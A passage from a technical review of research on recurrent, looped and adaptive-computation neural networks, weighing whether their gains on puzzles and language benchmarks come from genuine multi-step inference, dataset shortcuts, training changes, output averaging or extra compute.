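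*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) later retested Bansal's maze network and found a limit to this. The network solved all the test mazes up to 99 × 99 when these differed from the training mazes only in size. In every training maze, the starting point had only one open neighbour. When it could have several, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent, and more iterations did not help. The network also failed on mazes with loops, which were absent from its training data.

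Knutson and colleagues argue that the network had approximately learned dead-end filling, a standard method that closes off dead ends until only the route is left. Its output matched this method's on 98.8 percent of about 143,000 mazes, including many with loops, where dead-end filling also goes wrong. But dead-end filling would have handled the new starting points. The network had apparently learned a real iterative procedure that depended on one quirk of the training mazes, and making the mazes larger could not have revealed that dependence. *DART* (2026) attributes much of the remaining difficulty with extrapolation to invalid solutions vastly outnumbering valid ones, and changes the training without altering the network or adding a halting rule.

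### Six kinds of puzzle and a network without recurrence

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) made the widest recent comparison in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*. They trained a small recursive model (13.6 million parameters) separately on each of six kinds of puzzle. They also retrained three earlier recursive models (HRM, TRM and URM) and, as a control, an ordinary dense eight-layer transformer that processes each input once.

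In the Arithmetic puzzles, the model gets a list of numbers and the result of a calculation and must fill in the operators. Given 3, 4, 5 and the result 35, it should find (3 + 4) × 5. The test expressions use combinations of digits absent from training, and the out-of-distribution ones also have results from 102 to 201, while training results stop at 101. In Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells changes by a fixed rule, and the model must give the grid after k updates. The out-of-distribution items have new starting patterns or more updates than the model trained on. In ARC-AGI, the model must find the rule behind a few example grids, and the scores here allow two attempts. The other puzzles are hard Sudokus and 30 × 30 mazes in which the model must find the shortest path.

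| Puzzle | Dense control (%) | Best earlier recursive model (%) | New model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3 | 87.4 | 98.4 |
| Maze | 8.0 | 80.2 | 84.7 |
| Arithmetic, in-distribution | 78.5 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| Arithmetic, out-of-distribution | 7.5 | 36.2 | 71.2 |
| Game of Life, in-distribution | 8.2 | 55.4 | 66.1 |
| Game of Life, out-of-distribution | 7.5 | 55.3 | 65.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 59.5 |
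| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 11.7 |

The gaps on Sudoku, Maze and out-of-distribution Arithmetic are very large, as the serial-computation argument predicts for a network that cannot finish the necessary operations in eight layers.

However, the new model does up to 96 times as much computation as the control. Each step applies a shared four-layer block 12 times, for 48 layer applications, and the model takes up to 16 steps. Shakhvalieva and colleagues state that the dense network is a control for recurrence, not a compute-matched baseline, and they do not report its parameter count. A control with 48 or more separate layers might close much of the gap, as separate layers did in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. The main tests also ran without the learned halting rule, so the gains did not come from choosing when to stop.

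Extra computation alone is not enough either. TRM uses 5.25 times the control's computation per step, but it scored 7.1 percent on the in-distribution Game of Life items, slightly below the control. Training details also affected accuracy on the same puzzle. When the researchers processed each batch of 8,192 examples in four parts instead of all at once, out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 63.2 to 37.7 percent, although the model and its number of steps were the same.

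Shakhvalieva and colleagues then let trained models take more steps than they had in training. The extra steps helped mainly on Arithmetic and Sudoku, where a model could plausibly use them to search through possible answers. They helped little on mazes, ARC-AGI and Game of Life. In one Game of Life run that the researchers examined closely, accuracy rose by only about two points, peaked between steps three and five, and then stayed flat or drifted down until step 24.

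That is odd for a puzzle that seems to require one operation after another. Accuracy in the same run was also 64.0 percent both on ordinary items and on items ten updates beyond the training range. A model that simulated each update and made occasional mistakes should do worse on the longer items. Perhaps many patterns have mostly settled by then, so the extra updates change little. Whatever the reason, the Game of Life result is weaker evidence of step-by-step inference than the gap between 8 and 66 percent suggests.

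### Equal steps, different generalisation

The most informative experiment in the paper keeps the number of steps fixed and changes only how the model learns from them. During training, backpropagation works out how each update contributed to the final error. Recursive models usually do this only for the last few updates, because going back through all of them is expensive and can be unstable. Each step of this model has four cycles, and each cycle updates one internal state twice and then a second state once. Shakhvalieva and colleagues varied how many cycles, and how many of the first-state updates in each cycle, the training signal passed through. They trained eight models on Arithmetic with the same data and random seed:

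| Cycles in the gradient path | First-state updates per cycle | Total updates in the path | Final in-distribution accuracy (%) | Final out-of-distribution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 97.4 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 99.5 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 99.6 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 99.3 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 98.1 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 96.3 | 71.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 95.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 89.1 | 59.9 |

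Two of these models had gradient paths of six updates. The one with three cycles and one first-state update per cycle reached 99.6 percent accuracy in-distribution, but its out-of-distribution accuracy peaked at 17.9 percent and was 8.8 percent at the end of training. The one with two cycles and two such updates per cycle reached 96.3 percent in-distribution and 71.2 percent out-of-distribution.

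All eight models perform the same computation when they answer, so extra steps cannot by themselves account for the difference. Extra steps let a model carry out a general procedure, but whether it learns one depends on training. The model with the highest in-distribution accuracy is one of the worst generalisers, so choosing by the ordinary test score would have meant picking the wrong model. Shakhvalieva and colleagues attribute the low scores to models fitting regularities in the training range. This seems plausible because, for example, results above 101 probably require more multiplication, so a model that had learned the usual mix of operators for small results would make mistakes on larger ones.

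The exact pattern in the table is less reliable because each setting had a single run. Going from three cycles to four, with one update each, raises the final out-of-distribution score from 8.8 to 65.5 percent, but with another seed that jump might occur elsewhere. The paper's headline figure of 71.2 percent is probably somewhat optimistic, since it is the highest of the eight test scores in this table.

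### What puzzles can establish about language benchmarks

All of these problems are narrow and have exact rules, so they may have no bearing on language benchmarks. They are well suited to studying mechanism, though, because a completed Sudoku is almost impossible to guess and a researcher can lengthen a problem without changing its rules. One network that solves 512-bit strings after training on 32-bit ones is enough to show that repeated steps can carry out a general procedure. Networks can still learn shortcuts on such problems, as the maze starting points showed, but exact rules let researchers find those shortcuts by changing one property at a time.

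Results on puzzles cannot establish that the same mechanism is behind a gain on a language benchmark. The puzzle models are specialized. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained one model on four of the puzzles together, it solved 28 percent of the Arithmetic items and no mazes or Sudokus, although they stopped that run early. More importantly, a language benchmark may contain few questions that need a long sequence of operations. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) reports average accuracy on ten language tasks of 44.9 percent for an ordinary 12-layer transformer and 45.3 percent for a 24-layer one. If twice as many separate layers add so little, a gain from looping on those tasks would be hard to attribute to deeper inference.

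Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that looping a language model N times multiplies its training computation by about N, and that using this computation to train a model with N times as many parameters has usually worked better. They designed looped models to overcome that disadvantage and report that these beat an ordinary model with about the same training time.

The best evidence that the mechanism carries over to language again comes from *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. Saunshi and colleagues trained language models on general text and compared a block of four layers, used once or six times, with 24 separate layers:

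| Type of task | 4 layers, used once (%) | 4 layers, used six times (%) | 24 separate layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Answering from a given text | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Maths word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Short chains of assignments | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

An assignment-chain question might state that a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b, and ask for d. Looping closed about half of the gap between the 4-layer and 24-layer models on recall and about three quarters of it on word problems, and it more than closed the gap on assignment chains. The serial-computation argument predicts this ordering, since looping helped most where the model had to combine information from the prompt. But the looped model beat the 24-layer one only on the tasks that most resemble puzzles. Looping also more than tripled the score for recalling facts. Those questions mostly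 test what a model has memorised, so better inference is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

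## The case that gains come from regularities in the dataset

Language benchmarks lack the exact rules of a Sudoku, and anyone who writes thousands of questions leaves patterns in them, such as the link in SNLI between the word "nobody" and contradiction. A sceptic can argue that extra steps raise scores mostly by helping models use such patterns. The argument is strongest if models learn the patterns before they learn a multi-step procedure, and if the questions don't require several steps. There is good evidence for both. The evidence is more divided for Coconut, the latent-reasoning method researchers have examined most closely for shortcuts.

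### Why training finds the shortcut first

Training makes many small changes to a network, each meant to lower the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. A pattern that predicts the answer by itself lowers the loss as soon as the network starts to pick it up, but a multi-step procedure often does not. Suppose a question asks where the director of a certain film was born. Identifying the director lowers the loss only if the network can already get from a director to a birthplace, and that ability doesn't help here until the network can identify the director.

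A model can lower its loss considerably by learning a pattern in the answers, without using the questions at all. Suppose the right answer to a set of four-option questions is C 75 percent of the time. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option, so a model that gives every option 25 percent has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. If it learns only to give C 75 percent and the others 8.3 percent each, its average loss falls to 0.84. On the questions whose answer is C, the error signal (1 minus the probability of the right option) also falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so these questions now do less to teach the model anything else. Training on the remaining quarter of the questions still favours a better method, but there would be no such questions if the pattern had no exceptions.

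Hao and colleagues found that extra steps alone did not improve a model's accuracy on GSM8K. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, with Coconut's latent tokens but without the stages that gradually replace written reasoning, so only the answers guided training. It scored 14.4 percent, compared with 16.5 percent for a version with no latent tokens. The model apparently did not learn to use the extra steps, but this does not show that it learned a shortcut.

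### How extra steps could serve a shortcut

Suppose three independent cues each point to the right answer of a yes-or-no question 70 percent of the time. Following one cue gives 70 percent accuracy, and following the majority gives 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4 percent. A model that attends to only a few words per step could pick up one cue at a time. Its accuracy would stay at 70 percent after two steps, because the second cue can only agree with the first or leave a tie. Accuracy would rise to 78.4 percent after the third step and then level off, much as if the questions had required three steps of inference.

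This mechanism is hypothetical. One-pass classifiers also combine cues, as logistic regression did on SNLI, so extra steps would help only a model that cannot process all the cues at once. Neumann and colleagues' sentence-pair model is plausibly such a model, because it carries only a few weighted averages from one step to the next, but a large transformer is less likely to be.

### Two-step questions with one-step answers

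HotpotQA consists of 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. In its standard setting, a model receives ten paragraphs, two with the necessary facts and eight distractors. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It used BERT to read the question with one paragraph at a time, then took its answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. It scored 67.1 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, compared with 69.8 for the best leaderboard model they listed.

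One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. The reader is meant to use the reserve to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the reader can skip the first step and go straight to that paragraph.

People can use these shortcuts too. Graduate students scored 87.4 on 200 questions when given all ten paragraphs, and 82.1 when one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs was removed. Min and colleagues also sorted 100 "bridge" questions, in which one article leads to the other, and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak to make both necessary, as in the bonobo example. In 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer. Eight had never been two-step questions, and four had wrong or ambiguous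 answers. HotpotQA's comparison questions were less open to shortcuts. On those that clearly require two facts, such as which of two writers was born first, the single-paragraph model scored close to chance.

Harder distractors helped only to a limited extent. When Min and colleagues chose distractor paragraphs that fooled the model, its score fell to 46.8. Retraining with such distractors brought the score back up to 60.1, though the model still did not combine paragraphs.

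Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested whether other models use these shortcuts. One question is about which honour Kasper Schmeichel's father received from a football statistics body in 1992. The original paragraphs mention only one such honour, so a model can find it by matching keywords, without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal added fake documents in which the same keywords matched a different honour, given to someone else. A one-hop model's exact-match score fell from 42.3 to 26.7 percent. In 96 percent of the cases where the fake documents turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer included text from a fake document.

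So HotpotQA contains many shortcuts, and models use them. It does not follow that the *gain* from extra steps comes from shortcuts. Jiang and Bansal also trained a two-hop model, and compared it with the one-hop model both with and without extra training in marking the sentences that contain the evidence:

| Documents | Evidence training | One hop (%) | Two hops (%) | Two-hop lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
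| Original | no | 42.3 | 47.7 | 5.4 |
| With fakes | no | 26.7 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Original | yes | 43.1 | 46.4 | 3.3 |
| With fakes | yes | 34.0 | 32.3 | −1.7 |

Without evidence training, the two-hop model's lead grew when the fake documents blocked the shortcut, the opposite of what the sceptic predicts. With evidence training, the lead disappeared. The two-hop model also had the advantage of being trained to name the entity that links the two articles. A variant without that training led by only 1.0 point on the original documents but by 5.1 points with the fakes. The variant's architecture differed slightly, so the comparison is imperfect, but the second hop seems to have improved resistance to the fakes more than the score on the original documents.

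### A test that excludes known shortcuts

A model can also answer a two-step question, such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is, without identifying the singer, if it saw the song and the mother's name together in training. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) reported strong evidence that, for some types of question, language models do internally combine two remembered facts.

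In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called SOCRATES to rule out shortcuts. They give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could also associate Johansson with the United States, or guess the United States because it is a common answer.

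The test was limited to 7,232 questions whose first and last items never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the models' mostly undisclosed training data. For each model, it also excluded questions the model could answer with the person's name removed, and responses in which the model wrote out the middle step. The score is the share of right answers among the remaining questions for which the model knew both facts separately.

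Researchers tested 41 models. Two of the best, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, scored 7.6 and 8.4 percent overall. Those averages mostly reflect questions whose intermediate answer is a year, which make up 96 percent of the dataset and on which the two models scored about 6 percent. On questions whose intermediate answer is a country, they scored 84.5 and 82.6 percent. So models can combine facts without writing out the steps, but their ability to do so varies greatly with the type of question.

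Yang and colleagues then built a similar dataset without the precautions, and scores on it were about three times as high. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference, because the filter probably also removed many famous people, whose facts models recall most easily. In 85 percent of the questions in an older dataset about celebrities, the first and last items appeared together in a single public text collection.

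These results support the claim that benchmarks contain shortcuts more than the claim that extra steps help by exploiting them. The inflated scores came from models that answered directly. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning on the filtered questions, it scored 92.8 percent. Removing the shortcuts therefore probably increases the gain from written steps.

### Swapped tokens and planted cues

The most direct accusation against extra steps comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on Coconut. Their token swaps on 1,000 MMLU questions gave similar results for all four models:

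| Model | Latent tokens: own / swapped (%) | Answers changed (%) | Written reasoning: own / swapped (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9 / 61.0 | 17.9 | 62.8 / 43.4 | 52.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7 / 40.6 | 7.8 | 75.2 / 25.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3 / 69.9 | 11.4 | 75.2 / 37.3 | 62.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4 / 71.0 | 23.1 | 70.5 / 23.7 | 74.9 |

The latent tokens had some effect, since the swaps changed between 8 and 23 percent of the answers. For LLaMA 3 8B, the changes for better and for worse cancelled out. The written-reasoning columns also need careful interpretation, because reasoning about another question often supports a particular option. Two of the models fell to about 25 percent accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. This shows that the models follow the text they are given, but it is weaker evidence that their own text had contained the inference.

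Zhang and colleagues then planted cues in the training data of LLaMA 3 8B. For MMLU, they made C the right answer to about 75 percent of the training questions and left the test questions balanced. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, but C's share of the model's wrong answers rose from roughly 30 percent to roughly 70 percent.

For HotpotQA, they had GPT-4o write a passage of at least 400 words about each answer, without any hint that it was the answer. They trained one model with these passages and another without them. Then they tested both models on questions with a passage about the right answer, with no passage, and with a passage about a wrong answer:

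| Training | Passage about right answer | No passage | Passage about wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages | just over 60% | just over 60% | just over 60% |
| With passages | nearly 100% | 13% | nearly 0% |

The model trained with passages learned to name whatever the passage was about. Its answer changes to match an irrelevant edit, so it completely fails to meet the definition of inference used so far.

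Zhang and colleagues suspect that latent tokens encourage such behaviour. They point to the share of errors in which the model chose the planted wrong answer. This share was 20 percent after the first pass through the training data, when the model still wrote out all its reasoning, and nearly 100 percent from the second pass on, when it began using latent tokens. But by then the model had also had twice as much training on the cue. They did not include the obvious control, a model trained on the same cued questions for just as long without latent tokens.

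A model without latent tokens would probably have learned the same cue. One-pass models learned the telltale words in SNLI and the keyword matches in HotpotQA, and a 400-word passage about the answer is a much stronger cue. In the cued training set, naming the passage's subject always gave the right answer, so the model could fit the data without learning any other strategy. The experiment shows that a Coconut model is susceptible to shortcuts, but not whether latent tokens make a model more susceptible. It also does not show whether Coconut's published gains came from shortcuts, since those gains were on other datasets with no planted cues.

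### Where Coconut's published gains came from

Hao and colleagues reported gains on GSM8K and on two sets of artificial logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles state rules such as "every wug is a blicket" and ask which category something belongs to. ProsQA has more misleading branches and takes three to six links to solve. They also trained control versions of GPT-2 that went through the same stages of training. One had no latent tokens, and the other had pause tokens, which are identical blanks that pass no result from one step to the next:

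| Training of GPT-2 | GSM8K (%) | PrOntoQA (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut's stages, no latent tokens | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut's stages, pause tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |

On ProsQA, Coconut gained 20.3 points over the answers-only model, and the staged training alone accounts for 18.8 of them. On GSM8K, the staged training accounts for 5.1 of the 17.6 points gained. The other 12.5 came with the latent tokens, and pause tokens reproduced only a small part of them. Adding more latent tokens does not seem to help. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports accuracies between 31 and 33 percent on grade-school maths for every setting from 6 to 21 tokens.

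Later studies found similar results on the logic puzzles. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained single models to answer directly, with written reasoning or with latent tokens, so all three modes had the same training. With Coconut's method, GPT-2 scored 94.2 percent on ProsQA both with and without latent tokens. The tokens didn't improve its score on an enlarged version of GSM8K either (22.1 and 22.4 percent). But an ordinary Coconut model scored 33.1 percent there, so training in three modes may have kept the model from learning to use its latent tokens. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced the ordinary model's latent tokens with average ones, its maths score fell by 26 points, but its scores on both sets of logic puzzles did not change.

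Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the latent tokens from four Coconut models, and the models' scores on ProsQA fell by at most one point. The researchers also translated the models' internal states into words and found that the final answer was already dominant before the first latent token. They conclude that the models find the answer in a single pass and then copy it along, which they call a shortcut.

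Skipping the latent tokens is a different kind of shortcut from exploiting a pattern in the dataset, because the model may still be making the inference while it processes the question. ProsQA's chains have at most six links, and joining routes in pairs covers six links in three rounds, which GPT-2's 12 layers could in principle manage. Dilgren and Wiegreffe leave this possibility open. The answers-only model had the same questions and answers, so any simple cue in them was available to it, yet it scored about 20 points lower. The staged training therefore probably taught the other models something harder than a surface cue, but finding out whether that was inference would require tests on edited ProsQA problems.

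Starting from a pretrained model may also make it easier to skip the latent tokens. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, and those networks did depend on the latent tokens. A two-layer network scored 94.5 percent with them and 13.8 percent without. A 12-layer network scored 91.2 percent with them and 34.1 percent without, so having too few layers cannot fully explain the dependence.

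However, removing latent tokens from a trained model can exaggerate their value. When Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed them from a Coconut model in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.7 to 7.7 percent, far below the 21.6 percent that Hao and colleagues got from a model that had never had latent tokens. But a variant trained on a mixture of stages improved from 30.8 to 39.1 percent without its latent tokens. Aswal and colleagues object to sorting latent tokens into used and bypassed, as Zhang and colleagues do. They argue that the tokens' influence is a matter of degree and varies with the task.

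If shortcuts win because training rewards only the answer, then rewarding the intermediate steps should help. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, compared two methods that train latent tokens mostly through the answer, including Coconut, with two that match them to written steps. They then added noise about a hundred times as large as a typical latent token. These are the results for a LLaMA model with about one billion parameters:

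| Method | Training signal for latent tokens | ProsQA: clean / noisy (%) | GSM8K: clean / noisy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | mostly the answer | 99.4 / 99.4 | 37.0 / 20.6 |
| CODI | mostly the answer | 100.0 / 99.6 | 55.6 / 27.5 |
| SIM-CoT | written steps | 100.0 / 97.6 | 56.0 / 10.1 |
| CoLaR | written steps | 98.2 / 60.9 | 25.2 / 3.3 |

On GSM8K, the two methods that train with written steps depended more on their latent tokens. On ProsQA, only CoLaR did, so training with written steps does not reliably make a model use its latent tokens. Using them also does not guarantee accuracy, since CoLaR had the lowest clean score on GSM8K.

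In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) trained every latent position of a looped model to predict the corresponding part of a correct written solution. With three billion parameters, the model came within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K and beat it on average on maths datasets outside its training distribution. Earlier latent methods had fallen further behind written reasoning as models grew. Fan and colleagues found that their improvement required both the loop and the training on correct steps.

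## The case that gains come from training, averaging or extra compute

On ProsQA, a GPT-2 model that went through Coconut's staged training without any latent tokens gained almost as much as Coconut did. Coconut's gain may well be real, but it came mostly from the training. Other gains from adaptive computation could have similar causes, because making a model adaptive usually changes its training, its output and its amount of computation together. Any of these changes could raise a score even if the model used no shortcut and gained nothing from choosing its number of steps. For example, training over many steps can improve a model's answer after one step.

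Aswal and colleagues used two controls to separate the effects of training from those of recurrence in Coconut. The first is much like Hao and colleagues' pause tokens, and the second keeps the recurrence but changes the order of the training stages.

### Three claims that need different comparisons

People often treat three claims about adaptive models as one: that more steps help, that adaptive steps help more than fixed ones, and that the halting rule recognises hard inputs. Suppose half of a test's questions need one step and the other half need five, a model always fails with too few steps, and extra steps do no harm. Five ways of setting the number of steps would then give:

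| Number of steps | Average steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always one | 1 | 50 |
| Always three | 3 | 50 |
| One or five, at random | 3 | 75 |
| One on easy questions, five on hard ones | 3 | 100 |
| Always five | 5 | 100 |

The perfect halting rule beats a single step by 50 points, but so does always taking five steps, so that comparison shows only that more steps help. The perfect rule also beats a constant three steps by 50 points with the same average number of steps. Varying the number of steps at random reaches 75 percent, which accounts for half of that lead. Only the other 25 points depend on recognising which questions are hard.

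In this example, choosing the number of steps saves computation but never gives higher accuracy than always taking the maximum. An adaptive model can exceed that accuracy only if extra steps sometimes reduce it, or if something else about the model, such as its training, has improved.

### ACT against a constant number of repetitions

Graves had compared ACT networks with networks that took one step. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a fixed-step control called Repeat-RNN. It updates its state a constant number of times for each input and passes on the last state, with no halting unit and no averaging. They trained it on two of Graves's tasks, parity and addition, and counted a task as solved at 98 percent accuracy. The ACT rows show the penalty setting that solved each task fastest:

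| Task | Model | Average repetitions | Training steps to solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | One update per input | 1.00 | not solved |
| Parity | ACT | 1.81 | 53,000 |
| Parity | Two repetitions | 2.00 | 22,000 |
| Addition | ACT | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| Addition | Two repetitions | 2.00 | not solved |
| Addition | Three repetitions | 3.00 | 997,000 |
| Addition | Five repetitions | 5.00 | 514,000 |

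More steps clearly helped on both tasks, but adaptive steps did not help more than fixed ones. On addition, Repeat-RNN needed only three repetitions, compared with an average of about five for ACT, although it took slightly longer to train. With five repetitions, Repeat-RNN used about the same computation as ACT and trained in little more than half the time. ACT's averaging was not necessary either, because Repeat-RNN does none.

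The differences in training time are noisy. With ACT, parity took 53,000, 356,000 and 55,000 training steps at three successively weaker penalties, and with fixed repetition it took 22,000 to 49,000. It is safer to conclude that fixed repetition works than that it learns twice as fast as ACT.

Graves found that successful networks took more steps on parity inputs with more bits. Two repetitions can't process up to 64 bits one at a time, so these networks must have found a more parallel solution. With 128 units for 64 positions, the network may have been wide enough for something like the two-layer method described earlier. The number of steps can therefore rise with the number of bits even though the task doesn't require a step for each one.

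Both tasks are synthetic and limited in difficulty. The numbers to be added have at most five digits, so a small fixed number of repetitions is enough for the hardest case. A fixed number would waste far more computation if a few inputs needed a hundred steps and most needed two. It also has to be chosen for each task, since two repetitions failed on addition. But ACT needs tuning too, because its penalty has to suit the task. Of the four penalties that Fojo and colleagues tried, one failed on parity and two failed on addition.

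### A fixed-step control on a harder task

In *Beyond Memorization*, Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2026) tested ACT on a task with a hidden rule. The model receives ten successive states of a row of 20 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every update, the rule sets each cell according to its old value and those of the two cells on each side. The model has to work out the rule and predict the row one to four updates later. There are about 4.3 billion possible rules, and none of the test rules appeared in training, so a model can't succeed by memorising rules.

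An ordinary four-layer transformer predicted the whole row correctly 95 percent of the time for one update, 40 percent for two and less than 25 percent for three or four. Adding ACT to its layers improved its predictions for two updates but not for three or four. To test whether the improvement came from adaptivity or from more computation, Rodkin and colleagues replaced ACT with three iterations on every input. They chose three because ACT never averaged more than three iterations, so the fixed version did at least as much computation on average.

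When the models had to predict only the final row, the two versions performed about equally well. The fixed version was better for the ordinary transformer at two and three updates, but worse for a transformer with added memory at two updates. When the models also had to predict all the rows in between, ACT was better for both transformers at two, three and four updates. Rodkin and colleagues conclude that adaptivity either improves accuracy or matches it with fewer steps.

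The result for intermediate rows is better evidence for adaptivity than anything in the Repeat-RNN experiment, because extra computation can't explain it. Adaptivity should also help most on these rows, because the model predicts all the rows in parallel and the later ones need more applications of the rule. But ACT also averages its steps' outputs and trains with a time penalty, so replacing it with a fixed number of steps may have changed more than the allocation of steps. The claim about saving steps is weaker, since Rodkin and colleagues tried only a fixed count of three iterations, and two might have done nearly as well.

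### How averaging steps resembles an ensemble

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, so that some of their errors cancel out. ACT's weighted average can do the same with the outputs of successive steps. Suppose every step's output has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two steps have correlation c. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, and add up to 1, the variance of the averaged error is:

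σ² × [c + (1 − c) × (w₁² + w₂² + …)]

The squares of the weights in the ACT example (0.2, 0.5 and 0.3) add up to 0.38. Averaging would therefore cut the variance by 62 percent if the errors were independent, but by only 12 percent if their correlation were 0.8. The errors seem likely to be highly correlated, because each step starts from the result of the last one. Averaging can therefore raise a score even if no step makes an inference, but the benefit is probably smaller than that of combining separately trained models.

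Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020), in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, explicitly describe adaptive computation as an ensemble. In their method, DACT, every step produces an answer and an uncertainty between 0 and 1. The model mixes each new answer into a running answer, weighting the new one by the product of all earlier uncertainties. If the uncertainties from the first two steps are 0.9 and 0.5, the running answer after the second step is 90 percent second answer and 10 percent first. The third answer then gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which leaves final weights of 0.055, 0.495 and 0.45. The formula has no abrupt cut-off like ACT's, so gradient descent can adjust all of it.

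During training, DACT runs every step. At test time, it stops once the remaining steps could no longer change its top answer. Stopping early therefore saves time without changing the answer, so any gain in accuracy must come from how the model weights its steps or from training with that weighting.

Eyzaguirre and Soto added DACT to MAC, a network that normally takes 12 steps and answers from its last state. They tested it on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. With at most 15 steps, the DACT version scored 98.72 percent, compared with about 98.6 percent for the best version with a fixed number of steps. A fixed version with 15 steps did worse than one with 12, so DACT apparently made the network more robust to extra steps. Part of the small lead may also come from training, because they fine-tuned the 15-step DACT model from 12-step models.

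DACT had a clearer advantage with less compute, where it substantially outperformed fixed versions that used about the same number of steps. It also took more steps on the more complex types of question. However, the fixed networks didn't average the outputs of their steps, so the comparison combines the effects of averaging and adaptivity. A fixed-step MAC with the same kind of averaging would have helped separate them.

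Averaging may produce gains in some cases, but it did not help on GQA, a dataset of questions about more varied, real images. Fixed networks scored 77.5 percent whether they used two, three or four steps, and the DACT versions scored slightly lower, between 77.2 and 77.4 percent.

### Deeper networks with the same computation

A compute-matched control uses as much computation as the adaptive model, but in another form. For a looped model, the usual control is a deeper network with separate layers, as in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. If the looped model performs better, extra computation cannot fully explain the gain. If the deeper network does equally well, looping saves parameters but is not a better way to use the computation. This control does not test adaptivity, since both models can use the same depth on every input.

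In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis made this comparison with 116 training runs on ordinary text. Each model applied 20 layers per token. In the version with four loops, two layers at each end ran once, and a block of four layers in the middle ran four times. They estimated how many ordinary parameters a looped model is worth with this formula:

effective parameters = parameters used once + (number of loops)^φ × parameters in the loop

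A φ of 1 would mean that repeating a block is as good as adding new blocks, and a φ of 0 would mean that repetition adds nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times therefore multiplies its value by 4^0.46, or about 1.9. The model has eight distinct layers, four of which are repeated, so it is equivalent to a model with about 4 + 1.9 × 4 = 11.6 ordinary layers but takes as much compute as one with 20. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

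Schwethelm and colleagues also found a gain that came from training rather than from better loops. Sending the training signal back through only the last half of the loops saves computation, which can be used to train on more text. This lowered the prediction error, but φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38, so each loop became less useful. Adding parallel connections between loops also lowered the error, but it raised φ to 0.65. Judged by error alone, both changes would look like improvements to looping.

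Other comparisons from 2026 broadly agree on text prediction. *CHASE* (2026) reports that looped models beat ordinary models with the same number of distinct layers, but that deeper ordinary models still predict text best at equal computation. On downstream tasks, the looped models were competitive and sometimes ahead. Ciccone and colleagues compared models that all used 24 layers' worth of computation. A basic looped model averaged 42.9 percent on ten language tasks, their improved version averaged 44.8, and the ordinary model averaged 45.3. The improved version had only three distinct layers, but it used twice the computation of the ordinary 12-layer model and did no better.

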